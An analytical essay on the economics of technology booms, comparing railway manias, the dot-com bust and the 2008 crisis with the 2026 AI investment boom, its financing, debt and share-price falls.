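To judge whether the railway mania was worthwhile, we would need to know which lines companies would have built without it, and how much later. The fact that people still use the railways isn't enough. The profitable lines of the 1830s suggest that investors would have financed at least some of the later network without the mania.

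### Perez's sequence of speculation, crash and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez thinks a crash is a regular stage in the spread of a major technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since the 1770s, centred on early factories and canals, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and computers and telecoms.

Each revolution begins with an installation period. Financiers back many experiments, share prices stop tracking profits, and companies build too much infrastructure. After a crash, governments and businesses change their rules and habits to suit the new technology. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the economy and more people share the gains.

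The spread of online services after the dot-com crash fits this sequence well, but the railways fit it less neatly. Britain had manias in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, and the United States had three booms and busts in railroad construction between 1869 and 1896. A historian with hindsight can choose one of these crashes as the turning point, but an investor in 1873 could not have known that two more were coming. Odlyzko complains that research on business cycles and the spread of technology usually ignores or misrepresents the mania of the 1830s, which did not end in the usual way.

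The theory is also hard to test because there have been only five revolutions, and it gives no clear forecast for AI. If AI is part of the computer revolution, the crash came in 2000 and the economy should now be in the deployment period, but if AI is the start of a sixth revolution, its crash is probably still to come.

### Pástor and Veronesi's rational boom and bust

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer an explanation in which investors make no mistakes. In their model, a small new sector uses a technology that may raise or lower productivity, and nobody knows by how much. People watch how the sector performs and revise their estimates. The whole economy switches to the technology if

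expected gain in productivity ≥ allowance for the cost of switching + allowance for remaining uncertainty

When a technology is new, its failure would hurt only a tiny part of the economy. Investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares, so they don't demand a high return for the risk. As the whole economy gets closer to adopting the technology, a disappointment would hurt nearly every company at once. Owning other shares then gives little protection, so investors demand a higher return.

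The share in the earlier example pays a $5 dividend, and investors require a return of 8%. When good news about the technology raises expected growth from 5% to 6%, the price rises from $167 to $250. If wide adoption then raises the required return to 11%, the price falls to $100, even though the good news was true.

Investors in the model never expect prices to fall, and across all technologies they earn a fair return on average. The pattern looks like a bubble partly because historians study the technologies that ended up spreading through the whole economy, but investors at the time didn't know which ones would.

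Pástor and Veronesi found several signs of this in the dot-com years. Between 1997 and 2002, technology shares became about twice as sensitive to overall market movements, and their volatility tripled. They found a similar pattern in American railroad shares, which fell further than other shares before and during 1857, soon after railroads began expanding west of the Mississippi.

But Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* and found a serious problem with the theory. Prices rise and then fall only in a simplified version, in which the economy must adopt the technology on one fixed date or never. Close to that date, a little good news can change the outlook from "never" to "now", so the risk jumps and prices drop. In the more realistic version, the economy can adopt the technology at any time. Good news then brings adoption only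 slightly nearer, the risk rises gradually, and with the original settings prices keep going up. Pástor and Veronesi missed this because, for the realistic version, they reported prices only relative to the accounting value of companies' assets.

The historical evidence is also against this theory. If it were right, prices should have started falling while expected profits were still rising. Gutierrez and Ready found that the profits of Nasdaq companies fell sharply along with their share prices. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, built a daily index of British share prices for 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence that the theory explained the Railway Mania.

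A simpler rational explanation still holds, which is that uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable. If dividends in the example are equally likely to grow by 4% or 6%, the share is worth either $125 or $250, an average of $187.50. That is more than the $167 it would be worth if investors were sure of 5%. If growth then turns out to be 4%, the price falls by a third, even though investors had valued the share rationally. A crash alone therefore doesn't prove that the earlier price was irrational.

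### Innovations with and without bubbles

Most books on bubbles study only bubbles. Goldfarb and Kirsch instead started from 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 and asked which of them had led to speculation. They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty.** Nobody knows how companies will make money from the innovation, or which ones will.
- **Pure plays.** The public can buy shares in companies whose success depends on that one innovation.
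- **A persuasive story.** People can easily imagine how the technology will change the world. Aeroplanes are better for this than Bakelite, an early plastic.
- **Novice investors.** Many inexperienced people are buying shares.

Goldfarb and Kirsch scored the innovations on a scale from 0 to 8. *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in* quotes a summary saying that broadcast radio, aeroplanes and transistors had bubbles, while lasers, FM radio and the refrigerant freon did not. Goldfarb and Kirsch also found no speculation in insulin, though it saved many children's lives. A technology's importance therefore doesn't determine whether it has a bubble.

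Some cases are hard to classify. In mid-1879, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company struggled to sell shares at $50. It then settled a dispute with its main rival, and within months investors were paying $600. Shares in its successor rose from $145 in 1881 to $296 in 1883, fell to $150 the next year and later recovered to more than $200. These swings could be a boom and bust, or just the ups and downs of a risky company.

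Electric lighting is the most revealing comparison, because the same American system went on sale in Cleveland and London. In Cleveland, a small group of wealthy local people bought the shares and mostly kept them. In London, the stock exchange listed small companies and gave buyers two weeks to pay, so people could speculate with money they didn't have. Only London had a bubble. The cities differed in other ways too, but the technology can't explain the different outcomes.

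Goldfarb and Kirsch's theory is partly circular. They call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices were investing and a recognisable story was circulating. Those are also two of their four causes, so some of the match between causes and bubbles comes from the definition. A fairer test is whether the four conditions predict large rises and falls in price, regardless of who was buying. They applied their framework to 30 more recent technologies, which is a better check than fitting it to the original 58. They accept that the conditions only make a bubble more or less likely, and some technologies they rated as likely to have a bubble never had one.

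### How many cases there really are

Innovations such as insulin and the laser, which set off no boom, show that our memory of technology and speculation is largely selective. They help to estimate how often a new technology sets off a boom, but they are weak evidence that the AI boom will end well. Because AI has already had a boom, the relevant question is how often technology booms end in a crash.

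The forgotten booms in software and aircraft shares described earlier are better counterexamples because they did not crash within two years. But they were booms in share prices and probably did not involve as much construction as the railways did.

People looking for crashes chose the famous cases. *Boom and Bust*, a history by William Quinn and John Turner, has chapters on ten episodes, including the Railway Mania, land in Australia, bicycles in Britain and American housing. Only three or four of the ten centre on a new technology, so bubbles don't need one. The earlier railway mania of the 1830s, the best example of a technology boom that eventually rewarded its investors, has no chapter.

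Some of the famous booms were also linked, so there are fewer separate cases than there seem to be. Radio and electricity shares fell in the same crash after 1929, and internet and telecoms shares fell together after 2000. The Railway Mania of the 1840s happened partly because investors had profited from the railway boom of the 1830s. Adding the 1830s boom to the four in the table gives five episodes, two of them closely linked. Prices crashed in all five and patient investors did well in at least one, but five episodes are too few to give a reliable percentage for either outcome.

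## When a bust becomes a financial crisis

Prices crashed after all five of those technology booms, but the harm to people who had never owned the shares or bonds varied widely. Debt explains much of the difference. If investors buy with their own money, they bear most of the loss themselves. If they borrow, the loss can pass to their lenders, and then to businesses that had nothing to do with the boom.

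### How a loss spreads

Suppose a bank has lent 100, of which 90 came from depositors and other creditors and 10 from its owners. The 10 is its capital, the most it can lose and still repay its creditors in full. A shareholder has put 100 of her own money into shares. The loans and the shares then both lose 12% of their value.

| | Bank | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the loss | 100 | 100 |
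| Owed to others | 90 | 0 |
| Own money before the loss | 10 | 100 |
| Assets after the loss | 88 | 88 |
| Own money after the loss | −2 | 88 |

The shareholder is poorer and will probably spend less. The consultancy Oxford Economics estimates that consumers cut spending by about 14 cents for every dollar of financial wealth they lose, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. On that estimate, she would spend about 1.7 less. The bank has failed because it owes 90 and has only 88.

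Prices usually have to fall by much more than 12% before a bank loses 12% on its loans, because the property that borrowers pledge as collateral is normally worth more than the loan. If this bank's borrowers had pledged property worth 125 against loans of 100 and all of them defaulted, prices would have to fall by about 30% before the bank got back only 88. During a boom, rising prices make the collateral look ample, so banks lend more, and borrowers' purchases push prices higher. In a bust, falling prices reduce the value of the collateral, so banks lend less and prices fall further.

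Even a loss that the bank survives can do a lot of damage. If it loses 5% of its loans, it has loans of 95 and capital of 5. If regulators or creditors insist on 10 of capital for every 100 of loans, it can now support loans of only 50. It must raise new capital, which is hard in a bust, or cut its lending by 45, nine times the original loss. Some of the borrowers who lose their loans will be sound businesses in other industries.

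The bank could instead sell loans worth 45 to other investors. But if it has to sell quickly and buyers pay 10% less than the loans are worth, it gets 40.5 and its capital falls from 5 to 0.5. Other banks that hold similar loans may have to value them at the lower price, and then they need to sell too.

The bank's creditors can make all this happen within days. Depositors can usually withdraw their money at any time, while the bank's loans may last for years, so anyone who suspects trouble does best to withdraw before the others. In *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age*, Richardson and Sablik describe how withdrawals force banks to sell assets, the sales push prices down, and the lower prices weaken other banks and frighten their depositors.

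Even a false suspicion can cause a bank run. In 1884 a false rumour spread that the president of the Metropolitan National Bank in New York was using the bank's money to speculate on railroad securities, and the run that followed forced the bank to close. An association of the city's banks then checked the bank's accounts, announced that it was solvent and lent it $3 million, and the panic subsided.

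### Share bubbles and housing bubbles in 17 countries

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged bubbles*, tested the importance of debt using records from 17 rich countries between 1870 and 2013. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted share or house prices rose unusually far above the country's trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years, a much smaller fall than the 40% used in the study of industry booms. They matched each bubble with the next recession and noted whether a financial crisis occurred within two years of the recession's start.

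| Bubble before the recession | Recessions, 1870–2013 | Of these, with a financial crisis | Recessions since the Second World War | Of these, with a financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 15 (18%) | 26 | 2 (8%) |
| Shares only | 47 | 13 (28%) | 37 | 7 (19%) |
| Housing only | 12 | 5 (42%) | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Shares and housing | 22 | 13 (59%) | 18 | 11 (61%) |

Since World War II, one in five recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone involved a financial crisis. When the bubble included house prices, 14 of 25 did. *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences*, a San Francisco Fed summary by the same economists, describes the odds of a crisis in the housing cases as "better than even odds".

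Before the war, six of the ten recessions that followed share bubbles came with a financial crisis. Ten cases are too few to show that anything has changed since, but they are a reason not to assume that share busts will always be as mild as those of recent decades. The matching of recessions to bubbles is also loose, because a recession may begin years after a bubble bursts, and for other reasons.

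Jordà and his co-authors then divided the bubbles by whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than the country's historical average. The next table gives average income per person compared with its level when the recession began.

| Bubble and growth in bank lending | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble | +0.8% | +6.1% |
| Shares, slow lending growth | −1.4% | +4.8% |
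| Shares, fast lending growth | −1.1% | +2.5% |
| Housing, slow lending growth | −0.5% | +4.2% |
| Housing, fast lending growth | −4.6% | −1.9% |

Five years after a housing bubble with fast lending growth, people were still poorer on average than before the recession. After a share bubble with fast lending growth, average incomes had recovered by then but were 3.6 points lower than they would have been without a bubble, though this estimate is imprecise. In the postwar data, after allowing for conditions such as inflation and interest rates, the shortfall is 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

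Jordà and colleagues also found that faster lending growth made a financial crisis more likely after a bubble in house prices, but made no clear difference after a bubble only in shares. By itself, this finding would be reassuring about a boom in technology shares, even one funded by a good deal of borrowing.

### Predicting crises from borrowing and prices

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022), a later study, is less reassuring. Two of its four authors, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, also worked on the study of industry booms. The researchers used data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. For each country and year, they measured how much business debt had grown relative to GDP over the previous three years and how much share prices had risen, then checked whether a banking crisis began within the next three years.

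| Growth in business debt | Share prices in the bottom third for growth | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Middle fifth | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Highest fifth | 19% | 19% | 45% |

In a country in the bottom right cell, business debt had risen by at least nine percentage points of GDP and share prices by about 30% after inflation. The risk of a financial crisis was only slightly higher than usual when share prices rose without much borrowing. It was higher when debt grew fast without a share boom, and far higher still when both happened together.

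The same pattern holds for households. When household debt and house prices had both grown quickly, a crisis followed within three years 37% of the time. When businesses and households were overheating at once, a crisis followed in 15 of the 19 cases.

The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about share booms with heavy borrowing, the case that matters most for AI. One likely reason is that Jordà and his co-authors measured all bank lending to businesses and households together, while Greenwood and his co-authors measured only business debt, including bonds. Slow mortgage lending could hide a surge in business debt in the first measure, so the second is the better guide to a boom in which companies do the borrowing. But the second gave false alarms in the late 1990s, the closest parallel to the AI boom in the data, when business debt and share prices rose quickly together in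 several countries and no financial crisis followed.

Of the 75 warnings from business debt and share prices, 41 were not followed by a crisis, and economic growth after those 41 was about normal. The warnings also missed 30 of the 50 crises, or 18 if the household warnings are included. Greenwood and colleagues found that looser thresholds would have caught 41 of the 50, but four out of five warnings would have been false.

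As in the studies of share booms, one episode can count several times. Denmark's warnings in 2005, 2006 and 2007 all count as correct because it had a crisis in 2008.

On average, the first warning came nearly three years before a crisis, and only 13% of the business warnings were followed by a crisis within a year. No country's output fell by 2% or more in the year after a business warning, but in 40% of cases output fell that much in at least one of the next four years, so a calm year after a warning is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

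### Who took the losses in 1873, 2000 and 2008

In 1873, financial trouble spread to banks through railroad bonds. Stock-market crashes in Vienna led European investors to sell their American bonds, which lowered bond prices and made it harder for railroads to borrow. Many railroads needed new loans to repay old ones, and some defaulted on their debts to banks.

Jay Cooke's bank was especially exposed because it had lent its depositors' money to the Northern Pacific railroad. Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016) reports that one of his partners had complained a year earlier that this was cruel to the depositors. When the bank stopped paying out, it blamed two weeks of heavy withdrawals. Ahamed adds that New York's largest banks had refused to lend it any more. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and at least 100 banks failed nationwide. These were a small part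 of the banking system, and Financial History (2025) credits the New York banks' association with limiting the failures.

The panic was over by mid-October, but the slump lasted more than five years, so railroad debt may not explain all of it. Congress voted in 1874 to put more money into circulation, and President Grant vetoed the bill. According to James, Ahamed's book also blames the decision to base money on gold alone instead of on gold and silver. Prices fell, whether because of that decision or because of cheaper transport, and this made fixed debts harder to repay.

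Between 2000 and 2002 the losses fell mostly on shareholders, few of whom had borrowed to buy their shares. The Economist argues that the economic damage is limited when many investors each lose a little. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily, so bondholders and banks lost money when WorldCom and others went bankrupt. But bondholders have no depositors to repay, and telecoms loans were a modest part of the banks' lending. The homes that secured most American household debt also kept rising in value.

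In 2008 the losses came from mortgages. The United States had met Greenwood's criteria for household overheating every year from 2002 to 2006, and the estimated risk of a crisis within three years had risen from 31% to 51%. When house prices fell, many owners owed more than their homes were worth, so they could not repay their mortgages by selling. Some investment banks that held mortgage securities had about $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, so a loss of about 3% was enough to make them insolvent.

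These firms had few ordinary depositors. They relied on short-term loans from other institutions, some of which they had to renew every day, and in 2008 many of those lenders refused. Ben Bernanke, then head of the US Federal Reserve, later called this "an old-fashioned run in new clothes". According to the radio programme Fresh Air, only huge sums from the federal government prevented the collapse of leading financial institutions.

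The crisis also reached countries that had not had a boom themselves. In 2007, about a third of the countries in the study were in Greenwood's danger zone. Germany was far from it, but had a banking crisis the next year.

### How well the record fits today's lenders

Financial crises are rare, so all these percentages come from a small number of events. Jordà and his co-authors found only 46 recessions with a crisis in more than a century of data, and many of the postwar ones were part of the worldwide crisis of 2008. To check whether that crisis produced their results, Greenwood and his co-authors repeated their analysis with data ending in 2000. The business results hardly changed, and the household results became stronger.

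Researchers also disagree about what counts as a crisis. One list has British banking crises starting in 1973, 1991 and 2008, while the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff add 1984 and 1995. Across the same countries and years, the average chance that a crisis begins in a given country in a given year is 3.5% on one list and 2.8% on another. Greenwood and his co-authors got broadly similar results with three different lists, so the disagreement is a smaller problem than the shortage of crises to study.

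The institutions that guard against financial crises have changed more than the definition of a crisis. The United States had no central bank in 1873. Governments now insure most people's deposits, and since 2008 regulators have required banks to hold more capital. If the bank in the example had started with 15 of capital instead of 10, it would have survived the 12% loss with 3 left.

Financial crises still happen despite better protection. In the 17 countries, 29% of recessions before the Second World War came with a financial crisis, and 26% have since. One possible reason is that banks have lent more as governments have made banking safer. Bank loans rose from an average of 61% of GDP in 1980 to 114% in 2010.

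Much business lending has moved from banks to insurers and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. This is the hardest change to judge. A fund that uses only its investors' money resembles the shareholder in the example. If it has loans of 100 and loses 12%, its investors have 88 left and nobody else loses anything. If it borrowed half of the 100 from a bank, the same loss takes 24% of the investors' money, but the bank is still repaid in full. The bank would lose money only if the fund's loans lost more than half their value.

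The Economist uses this reasoning to argue that AI losses would hurt insurers and funds but would probably not bring down the financial system. Ahamed is more worried because some private credit funds let investors withdraw money that the funds have lent out for years at a time, which reminds him of Jay Cooke's bank. Unlike a bank, a fund can limit withdrawals without causing a panic, but it then has to slow or stop its lending, and companies that depended on it must find money elsewhere.

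The historical data can't settle this argument. The lending data that Jordà and his co-authors used leave out such lenders even for 2008, when they mattered a good deal in the United States and Britain. The later study uses a broader measure of business debt, but it doesn't separate bank loans from bonds held by pension funds.

### Who lent, how much, for how long and against what

A forecaster therefore can't tell from share prices and total spending alone whether a boom is more like the one before the 2000 bust or the one before the 2008 crisis.

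Lenders borrow from one another. A data centre, for example, may owe money to a private credit fund, which owes money to a bank. A forecaster therefore has to trace the debt past the first lender, to investors who have put in their own money and can't withdraw it early.

The size of the losses matters mainly relative to the capital of the lenders who bear them. Lenders with 1,000 of capital between them can bear losses of 100, but the same losses would be disastrous if they all fell on a few lenders with 80 between them.

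The risk of a financial crisis depends partly on how soon borrowers must repay or renew their loans, and on how soon lenders must repay their own creditors. A company that has to refinance during a bust may fail even if its business is sound. Cooke's bank failed because its own debts came due too soon.

Finally, collateral protects a lender only if someone will buy it in a bust. A family can live in a repossessed house whatever has happened to the builder, but a half-built railway is worth little to anyone except another railway company, which is probably short of money too. Some collateral also loses its value before the loan ends. If a company borrows for ten years to buy chips that are nearly worthless after five, the lender has to rely on the company's other income for the second half of the loan.

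## The AI boom compared with earlier booms

American companies plan to spend a larger share of national output on AI than earlier generations spent on railroads, highways or the internet. Much of the equipment they are buying will wear out within a few years. But revenue from AI is growing far faster than railway revenue did in the 1840s.

### How much companies are spending

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American investment in AI data centres, their equipment and their power supply will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. This total covers 183 gigawatts of capacity that he expects companies to finish by 2032, plus spending in those years on another 118 gigawatts. The country now has about 57 gigawatts of data centres, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

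In October he lowered the estimate to about $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP a year, according to Emirates 24/7's *The $30 trillion AI question*. The new figure allows for announced projects that companies will cancel or shrink (EconoTimes, *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*, 2026). Columbia Business School reported an earlier version of only 2.8% of GDP.

By his figures, spending on American railroads averaged 2.2% of GDP a year in the late 1800s, while spending on interstate highways and on the telecoms boom of the 1990s each averaged a little over 1%. In their peak years, railways took nearly 5% of GDP in the United States and about 7% in Britain, a larger share than AI is likely to take in an average year. The comparison also sets planned spending on AI against actual spending in earlier booms. Companies never built all the railways that Parliament approved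 in the 1840s, and they may not build all the data centres now planned.

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet raised their combined capital expenditure from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expected it to pass $800 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give $380 billion for the five largest American technology firms in 2025. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out many data centres that other companies own and rent to the five. Larger figures usually cover a longer period or the whole world. For example, the consultancy PwC's projection of $30 trillion covers data centres worldwide up to 2050.

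### The revenue they need

Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in October that the American AI industry would need revenue of about $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 to earn investors a return of 10% a year. His September estimate was $3.7 trillion.

A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. A campus that draws one gigawatt costs about $41 billion, of which $28 billion pays for chips and other computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty. In its first year the campus must earn enough to cover wear and a 10% return:

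28/5 + 13/20 + 0.10 × 41 ≈ $10.4 billion

For 188 gigawatts of new campuses, that is about $1.9 trillion a year, before anyone pays for electricity, staff, research or taxes.

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in around $100 billion a year. Their revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to reach $3.7 trillion by 2032. At 40% a year, still very fast for large companies, it would be about $750 billion in 2032 and would not reach $3.7 trillion until about 2037. Most of the chips companies bought before 2032 would have worn out by then.

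Revenue across the whole industry has to grow by about 50% a year from Bernstein's figure of just under $300 billion. The required growth may be higher, because an industry total can count the same money twice, once when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays for its computers. The consultancy Bain estimated that hyperscalers and other AI companies need more than $4.2 trillion of new revenue in the next five years. The methods differ, but every estimate of the revenue needed is many times what the industry earns now.

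Anthropic's revenue in the first part of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*, which gives the period as six months in one place and nine in another. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 13% to 25% in the year to October. British railway investors in 1845 were counting on revenue rising tenfold within about five years, but it rose only 2.5-fold in seven. AI companies need a larger increase than the railways did, but their revenue has so far grown much faster.

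### Chips that wear out

Hyperscalers assume that their servers will be useful for five or six years. Kshirsagar (2026) calls that assumption questionable in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda*. In the example above, equipment that lasted only three years would raise the campus's yearly cost from $10.4 billion to $14.1 billion, so overestimating how long chips last could matter as much as misjudging customer demand.

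In 2025, The Economist estimated that the average American technology firm's assets last nine years, compared with fifteen for telecoms assets in the 1990s. The estimate covers all of a firm's assets, which is one reason it is higher than the lifespan hyperscalers assume for their servers. The fibre-optic cables of the dot-com years could lie unused until there was enough traffic to fill them, but a chip is close to worthless after five years of disuse. A bust would therefore leave later users with buildings and power lines but little of the most expensive equipment.

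One advantage of chips' short life is that a glut ends sooner. Suppose companies own 40% more chips than customers need, and a fifth of the original stock wears out each year. If they stop buying, the surplus disappears in less than two years. By contrast, two rival railway lines between the same towns could compete for decades. A shorter glut helps companies that survive it, but not a lender whose borrower has already failed.

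### From cash to debt

Until recently, hyperscalers paid for data centres mainly from the profits of their other businesses. In 2025 their balance sheets still looked "rock solid" to The Economist. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The table shows the Bank's estimates, as reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), and two figures from The Week.

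| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $214 billion | Borrowing in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up from $83 billion in 2025 | The Week |
| Over $305 billion | Bonds from hyperscalers in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings | Bank of England |
| $850 billion | All AI-related borrowing in the United States | The Week |
| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' total debts plus commitments that their balance sheets leave out | Bank of England |

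The last figure is much larger because it includes promises as well as loans. If a company agrees to rent a data centre for 15 years at $1 billion a year, it has promised $15 billion but borrowed nothing. In return it gets the use of the building, which it may be able to sublet. The promise becomes dangerous if AI revenue disappoints, because the rent is still due and other tenants will be hard to find.

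A separate company set up for a single project often borrows the money. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the computers that Anthropic uses. About $35 billion of it pays for chips designed by Google, and the chip company Broadcom has promised to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres that the company Fluidstack rents, and Google has made a similar promise in case Fluidstack stops paying. The lenders are therefore partly relying on Google and Broadcom. An investor who looked only at the loans on Google's balance sheet could miss this risk.

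The largest borrowers are still much stronger than the railway companies of the 1840s, which had no other business to fall back on. Their operations bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Smaller companies that rent out AI computers are in a weaker position. The listed ones, such as CoreWeave, owe about $100 billion, nine times their yearly revenue. According to Investing News Network (2026), CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply in October, and the company later said it would borrow against its customers' contracts rather than sell ordinary bonds at such prices.

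### Suppliers who pay their customers

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends the money renting computers from a cloud company, which spends $7 billion of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $7 billion in sales and the cloud company reports $10 billion, though nobody outside the industry has paid for anything yet.

Circular financing, in which money passes back and forth between the same companies, is common in the AI industry. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, found that more than half of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft account for almost half of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic rents data centres from all three.

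These deals aren't necessarily a sham, since the chips exist and the developer may use them to make something people want. Some of the money that the cloud companies pay Anthropic comes from their own customers, who use Claude through them. But sales of this kind can grow for years without showing how much outsiders will pay, and then shrink quickly if the investors stop investing.

In a bust, suppliers can also lose money they have committed to their customers, on top of lost sales. Nvidia has agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, so it would have to pay for idle chips while selling fewer new ones. Makers of telecoms equipment such as Lucent lent money to their customers in the late 1990s, and lost both loans and sales when those customers failed.

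### Share prices and profit forecasts

The ratio of American share prices to companies' average earnings over ten years has averaged 17.6 since 1880. It reached 32.6 in 1929 and 43.5 in early 2000, according to the financial historian Edward Chancellor in *Valuing AI* (Grantham 2026, part two). In November 2026 it was close to the 2000 peak, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). The ratio averaged 25 in the industry run-ups that crashed.

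Comparing share prices with average profits over ten years makes companies look expensive if their profits have recently soared, as some companies' have. Nvidia earned over $120 billion last year, up from just over $4 billion in 2019. insider.gr's *Τι θα συμβεί αν σκάσει η «φούσκα» της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* reports that Bloomberg Economics judged the seven leading technology companies less overpriced than Cisco, Intel, Dell and Microsoft had been before the crash of 2000.

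Owen Lamont, the fund manager who argued that talk of a bubble doesn't prevent one, distrusts defences of the boom based on expected profits. In May 2026 analysts expected the profits of large American companies to grow by 20.2% a year over the next three to five years, more than the 18.6% they expected at the peak in 2000. In *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*, he points out that since 1985 analysts have predicted average annual growth of 13%, while actual growth has been about 7%. Over five years, growth of 20.2% a year would multiply profits by 2.5, while growth of 7% would multiply them by 1.4, leaving them 44% below the forecast.

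Lamont also gives the carmaker Tesla as a counterexample. In 2016 he thought its shares were absurdly expensive, but the company then grew enough to justify the price. One success can't show how often such hopes come true, and the long record of forecasts suggests that for the whole market they usually don't. But his evidence comes from forecasts made in many different conditions, so it doesn't rule out exceptionally high profits from an unusual technology.

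### The falls of 2026

Chip makers led the rise in share prices and then the fall. Shares in Micron, which makes memory chips, rose by 87.8% in May 2026. As a sign of how wild the market is, Lamont measures how widely monthly returns differ among the world's shares. In May his measure was 15.6%, twice its average since 1995. Only December 1999 and February 2000 had higher readings, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*.

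The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the main index of US-listed chip makers, peaked on 22 June. By mid-July it had fallen 20.2%, according to Globes' *מניות השבבים נכנסו לשוק דובי. אבל האנליסט הזה לא מודאג*. One cause was Kimi K3, a cheap and capable Chinese AI model, which raised fears that American companies would have to cut their prices. AI shares fell again in September, after the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development, but chip makers recovered within about a week. In October the chip index lost more than 12% in seven trading days but was still up nearly 60% for the year, as Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks’ On Track For 8-Day Slide Erasing $2 Trillion* reported.

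The worst falls came in November. On 5 November the chip index had its worst day since March 2020, when it dropped 12.3% after disappointing results from the chip designers Qualcomm and Arm (Cingari, *Chip Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020*). In the week to 20 November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended that week more than 10% below its October record.

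On Monday 23 November the chip index jumped 14% when Jensen Huang, who had resigned as head of Nvidia, returned. It lost nearly 8% the next day and another 1.4% on Wednesday, closing about 24% below its 29 October level, according to AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop*. Prices then recovered somewhat, and the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025. In early December Nvidia's shares were still 38% below their peak, and Oracle's and CoreWeave's were down 70%.

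Investing News Network attributes most of the year's swings to the cost of funding AI and relatively few to doubts about demand. The US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates for the first time since 2023. Higher rates can lower share prices even if profit forecasts don't change. If investors required a 9% return instead of 8%, the $167 share in the earlier example would be worth $125.

### Has the AI boom already crashed?

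A widely held fund of 30 chip makers gained 111% in the year to mid-July 2026, while the S&P 500 gained 18%. The fund had been about a quarter higher at its June peak, so chip makers almost certainly met Greenwood and colleagues' test for a run-up, which requires stocks to double in two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points.

Chip makers also showed several of the warning signs in that study. Their gains had accelerated, with share prices rising 111% in the last year after rising about 66% over the previous four years combined. Their shares were also volatile, with the chip index falling by 10% or more five times by October, and the whole market was expensive. Few new shares were being issued at the start of the year, which persuaded Lamont in February that there was no bubble yet. Then the rocket company SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and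 Anthropic's sale was the largest on record.

The study's threshold for a crash was a fall of 40%.

| Shares | Fall from 2026 peak | Date | Past the 40% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 42% | 20 November | Yes |
| Hyperscalers | 27% | November | No |
| Nasdaq-100 | About 20%, briefly | 25 November | No |
| S&P 500 | Just over 10% | 20 November | No |

The hyperscaler figure comes from Krugman. By this standard, chip makers have crashed and the rest of the AI boom has not. But the fall in chip makers' shares is close enough to the 40% threshold that measuring it differently could change the result. The figure is for a fund of 30 companies, which isn't the same as one of the study's 48 industries, and using only month-end prices might give a fall of less than 40%.

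The fall has also not reversed the boom. In mid-July, the fund was about 20% below its peak but still up 66% for the year, so a price 42% below the peak would be about a fifth higher than at the start of 2026. Goetzmann's definition requires prices to fall back to where the boom began, so by that definition no bubble has burst yet.

The same test is unsuitable for single companies, whose shares can double because of a new product and halve because of a lawsuit. Such events average out across an industry. Ned Davis Research applied the test to companies in the S&P 500 and found that 29 met the definition of a run-up on 30 October 2025, compared with 46 at the peak in 2000. It judged 18 of the 29 to be AI companies. Sherwood News' *Chip stocks are in a bubble, at least by this definition* reports that the firm acknowledged Greenwood's study was designed for industries. The study's crash rate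 of about one in two therefore doesn't apply to the 29 companies. The 15 chip makers that were down by more than half on 5 November also don't count as 15 separate crashes, since they fell together and largely for the same reasons.

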